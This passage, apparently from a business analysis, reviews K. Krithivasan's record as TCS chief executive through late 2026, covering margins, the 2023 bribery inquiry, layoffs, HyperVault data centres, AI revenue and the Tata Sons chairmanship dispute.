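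Even so, Krithivasan has missed his own margin target of 26–28%. TCS reached 26.0% in one quarter, January–March 2024, but has not done so over a full year. Its 25.0% margin in FY2026 was its best in four years, which the company credited partly to exchange rates and a smaller share of senior staff. The margin has since slipped, after pay rises in April 2026.

He has been better at winning contracts than at increasing revenue. TCS signed contracts worth $42.7 billion in FY2024 and $40.7 billion in FY2026, compared with $34.1 billion in the year before he took over. These totals include renewals, and TCS earns the money over many years, so a large part of each year's signings only replaces expiring work.

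### The bribery allegations of 2023

On 23 June 2023, three weeks after Krithivasan took office, the newspaper Mint reported a whistleblower's allegation that TCS managers had taken bribes from staffing firms. The complaint concerned the resource management group, which assigns people to projects. When TCS has no suitable employee free, it brings in contractors through these firms, which earn money on each person they place and so have a reason to pay the managers who choose between them.

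TCS told the stock exchanges that the group did not recruit employees and that the matter involved no fraud against the company and no financial impact. The first point was a weak defence because the allegation was mainly about contractors. At the shareholders' meeting on 29 June, Chandrasekaran said that complaints had reached the company in February and March, before Krithivasan became chief executive, and that it had found six employees in breach of its code of conduct.

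In October 2023 TCS announced that its investigation had found 19 employees involved. It had dismissed 16 of them, moved the other three out of the group and barred six staffing firms. The company still maintained that it had suffered no financial loss. However, it did not publish the investigation, and a firm that pays bribes usually recovers the cost through its fees. Krithivasan was in charge when the investigation ended, but there is no public account of which decisions were his.

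### The first reorganisation

Within months of taking office, Krithivasan dropped Gopinathan's four groups, made the industry units responsible for customers again, and divided the banking business he had led by region.

In a letter that TCS published with its FY2024 results, Krithivasan called the transition "very stable and seamless" and said the company had "refocused on our industry and technology expertise". The results do not show whether the new structure helped, because demand fell across the industry at the same time.

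The chief operating officer, N. Ganapathy Subramaniam, retired in May 2024. TCS did not fill the post until April 2025, when it appointed Aarthi Subramanian, according to the investment site Wealthy. She knew TCS well, but since 2017 she had worked at Tata Sons with Krithivasan's chairman, Chandrasekaran, who had brought her in as the group's chief digital officer.

### The job cuts of 2025

In July 2025 TCS announced that it would dismiss about 2% of its workforce, or roughly 12,000 people, over the financial year, mostly in middle and senior grades. A month earlier it had tightened its rules on time "on the bench", when employees are between projects and draw a salary while no customer pays for them. The new rules required employees to work on customers' projects for at least 225 days a year and limited their time on the bench to 35 days.

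Krithivasan told the news site Moneycontrol that the company was dismissing people whose skills did not match its needs or for whom it could not find a project. He denied that AI had made staff so productive that TCS needed fewer of them. But he also said AI was one of the changes in working methods that required different skills, and the company's statement listed the use of AI "at scale" among the aims of the wider overhaul. His denial therefore does not rule out that AI contributed to the cuts indirectly, by changing the skills TCS needed.

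Phil Fersht, who heads the research firm HFS, thought AI mattered more than that. He argued that it was eroding a business model built on large numbers of people and that customers were demanding price cuts of 20–30%. On this view, AI can lead to job cuts before it does any of the work, because customers expect it to produce savings and negotiate lower prices in advance. This is compatible with Krithivasan's explanation.

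Employee groups objected to the scale of the cuts and the way TCS carried them out. The Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES) asked the labour ministry to intervene and alleged that managers were pressing people to resign, which would make dismissals look voluntary. Another union, UNITE, claimed that as many as 30,000 jobs were at risk. TCS called such figures inaccurate, repeated that the cuts were limited to 2% of staff, and said it was giving those affected severance pay and help finding other work.

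The argument worsened after the next results, which showed that headcount had fallen by 19,755 between June and September 2025, to 593,314, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. NITES pointed out that this was nearly 8,000 more than the job cuts TCS had announced for the whole year. Sudeep Kunnumal, the head of human resources, replied that TCS had so far dismissed only about 1% of its staff, or some 6,000 people. If he was right, the other 13,700 or so left for other reasons and TCS did not replace them. People Matters reported that the company set aside ₹1,135 crore for severance that quarter.

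Headcount fell by about another 11,000 in the following quarter and then began to rise. From June to December 2025 it fell by nearly 31,000, which was two and a half times the announced cut and close to the figure from the union UNITE. There is no evidence, however, that TCS dismissed that many people. In an October 2026 interview with Business Standard, *No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS* (2026), Subramanian said the dismissals were over and that TCS had announced this at the end of FY2026.

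### HyperVault and AI revenue

With the same results in October 2025, TCS announced that it wanted to become the world's largest provider of AI technology services, according to The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025). It also said it would spend about $6.5 billion over five to seven years to build data centres in India with a total capacity of one gigawatt. A new subsidiary, HyperVault, would own them.

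Data centres are an unusual business for TCS. Its software contracts need people and little equipment, so it can pay most of its profit to shareholders, whereas a data centre needs few people but its owner has to pay for land, buildings, power connections and cooling long before a customer moves in. The budget of $6.5 million per megawatt is too small to include the AI chips, so TCS would be more like a landlord, with customers bringing their own computers. Krithivasan expected to serve start-ups, government bodies and the large cloud companies, with the first revenue 18 to 24 months after work began, or April 2027 at the earliest.

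TCS is sharing the cost with the private equity firm TPG, which made an initial investment of $1 billion, and TCS also plans to borrow. HyperVault's first customer is OpenAI, which agreed to a partnership starting with 100 megawatts, with an option to expand to one gigawatt. The chipmaker AMD is working with HyperVault on a design for racks of AI computers. If OpenAI takes up the whole option, HyperVault will fill its planned capacity but depend heavily on one tenant.

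The move into data centres may not have been Krithivasan's idea. People inside TCS say Chandrasekaran was instrumental in it, according to Business Standard's *After N Chandrasekaran's exit, TCS loses its key man on the inside* (2026). Krithivasan presented the plan to investors, and Subramanian has since reported on its progress and the related partnerships.

The AI revenue that TCS now reports every quarter comes from work for customers and has little to do with HyperVault's data centres. TCS (2026) put it at $1.8 billion a year for October–December 2025, which is that quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* that the figure had risen to $3.1 billion by July–September 2026, or just over 10% of all revenue.

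That is fast growth, but much of it seems to have replaced other revenue. Between October–December 2025 and April–June 2026, quarterly AI revenue grew by about $200 million while total revenue grew by $115 million, so other revenue fell by about $85 million. Some customers probably moved spending from older kinds of work to AI. TCS may also have started to count some projects as AI that it would once have labelled differently. Subramanian described AI as "an umbrella term" that also covers digital and other technologies.

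### The July 2026 reshuffle

On 12 July 2026, Krithivasan and Subramanian announced new managers and new units in memos to staff. They split the Americas banking unit, giving the western United States to Rakesh Kumar and the east to Mohan Veeturi. Susheel Vasudevan, who had run the whole unit since Krithivasan's first reorganisation, moved to a strategic role reporting to the chief executive. Reuters also listed five new groups, which cover travel and transport, energy and utilities, the US West Coast, the business software ServiceNow, and what TCS calls autonomous business services, in which AI runs much of a customer's back office.

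Banking revenue had grown 1.6% in constant currency in the previous three months, faster than the company's 0.4%. The split therefore looks more like an attempt to give two managers a closer view of a very large business than a response to trouble in banking. It also extends the division by region that Krithivasan began in 2023.

Free Press Journal's *TCS Announces Major Leadership Reshuffle, Revamps BFSI, Cybersecurity, and Energy Units* called it the company's largest leadership overhaul in three years. But Subramanian said in October that she "would not call it a very big rejig" and that TCS had only separated some industries it used to group together. Banking grew again in July–September and was 3.9% larger than a year earlier, but that was too soon for the new structure to have made much difference.

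### What Krithivasan has said about AI and jobs

In April 2024, Krithivasan told the Financial Times that AI could leave "minimal" need for call centres. He expected software to predict why a customer was about to call and deal with the problem first, perhaps within a year or so. He said he had seen no job losses from AI so far and that demand for people with technical skills would grow. The forecast applied to some of TCS's 601,546 employees at the time, since the company answers calls and runs back offices for clients, but it does not publish how many people do that work.

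In July 2025, just after headcount had reached 613,069, Krithivasan denied that AI productivity was behind the dismissals. A year later, when TCS had 593,798 employees, he said that the company did not expect AI to reduce its overall workforce. According to the headline of Business Today's *TCS CEO dismisses AI job cut fears* (2026), he said that the workforce would continue to grow. AskFuzz, a site that summarises company news, reported a weaker claim, that he expected no "drastic reduction" because employees would move into new roles such as training AI models. A slow decline in headcount would be consistent with the AskFuzz version but not with the headline.

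The headcount figures since that statement support it so far. TCS added about 4,300 people in the next quarter and had 598,056 employees on 30 September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore in FY27* (2026). That was still almost 17,000 fewer than in March 2023.

TCS's workforce can shrink without AI taking anyone's job, because it shrinks whenever the company hires fewer people than leave. About 13% of its IT-services staff leave each year, which would be nearly 80,000 people if the rate held across TCS. The workforce fell by over 13,000 in FY2024, when TCS had announced no large layoffs and few customers were using generative AI for much beyond trials. It more likely fell because TCS had hired heavily during the boom and then had less work for people to do.

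The same turnover could also hide jobs that AI has removed. If a team of ten can do its work with nine, TCS can wait for someone to leave and hire one graduate fewer, and the loss will not appear in any count of layoffs. Revenue per employee rose 13%, from about $45,400 in FY2023 to $51,400 in FY2026. Labour-saving AI would raise this figure, but so would higher prices or fewer staff between projects. TCS does not publish the figures that could separate these causes, such as the hours a typical project takes with and without AI, so neither Krithivasan nor his critics can prove their case from the public record.

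### The dispute at Tata Sons

On 12 August 2026 Chandrasekaran announced that he would not seek another term as chairman of Tata Sons after his current one ended on 20 February 2027. Tata group shares lost about ₹44,000 crore around that time, 81% of it at TCS, according to a Business Standard headline the next day. Peter Bendor-Samuel of Everest Group said Krithivasan would have to "educate the new team" about the business and persuade it to let TCS keep more of its earnings.

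Those earnings are the main reason the chairmanship matters to him. TCS paid ₹39,571 crore in dividends for FY2026, about three-quarters of its profit before one-off items, and nearly ₹28,500 crore of that went to Tata Sons. Data centres and AI need investment, and Bendor-Samuel thought TCS would also have to accept lower margins. A chairman who had run the company himself might agree to that more readily than one who saw TCS mainly as a source of cash.

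Tata Sons' decision in September to keep Chandrasekaran for another five years removed the immediate problem but raised the possibility of conflict with the Tata Trusts. Shares in other Tata companies rose on the news. Business Standard's *N Chandrasekaran's five-year extension lifts Tata stocks, but not TCS* (2026) reported that TCS shares did not, because investors were worried about AI, geopolitical risks and high bond yields. On 8 October, when Krithivasan presented the July–September results, TCS shares closed at ₹2,075. They had fallen by more than a third since the start of the year and were about 35% below their price on the day after TCS named him chief executive.

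Subramanian said that month that the dispute had had "absolutely no impact on business" and that no customer had asked about it, although she and Krithivasan had met many that quarter. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but her claim is plausible because a bank choosing a software supplier has little reason to care who chairs the supplier's parent company. The dispute is more likely to affect Krithivasan through the board. If the extension stands, Chandrasekaran will probably still be chairman in mid-2028, when Krithivasan's five-year term ends and the directors must renew it or choose his successor.
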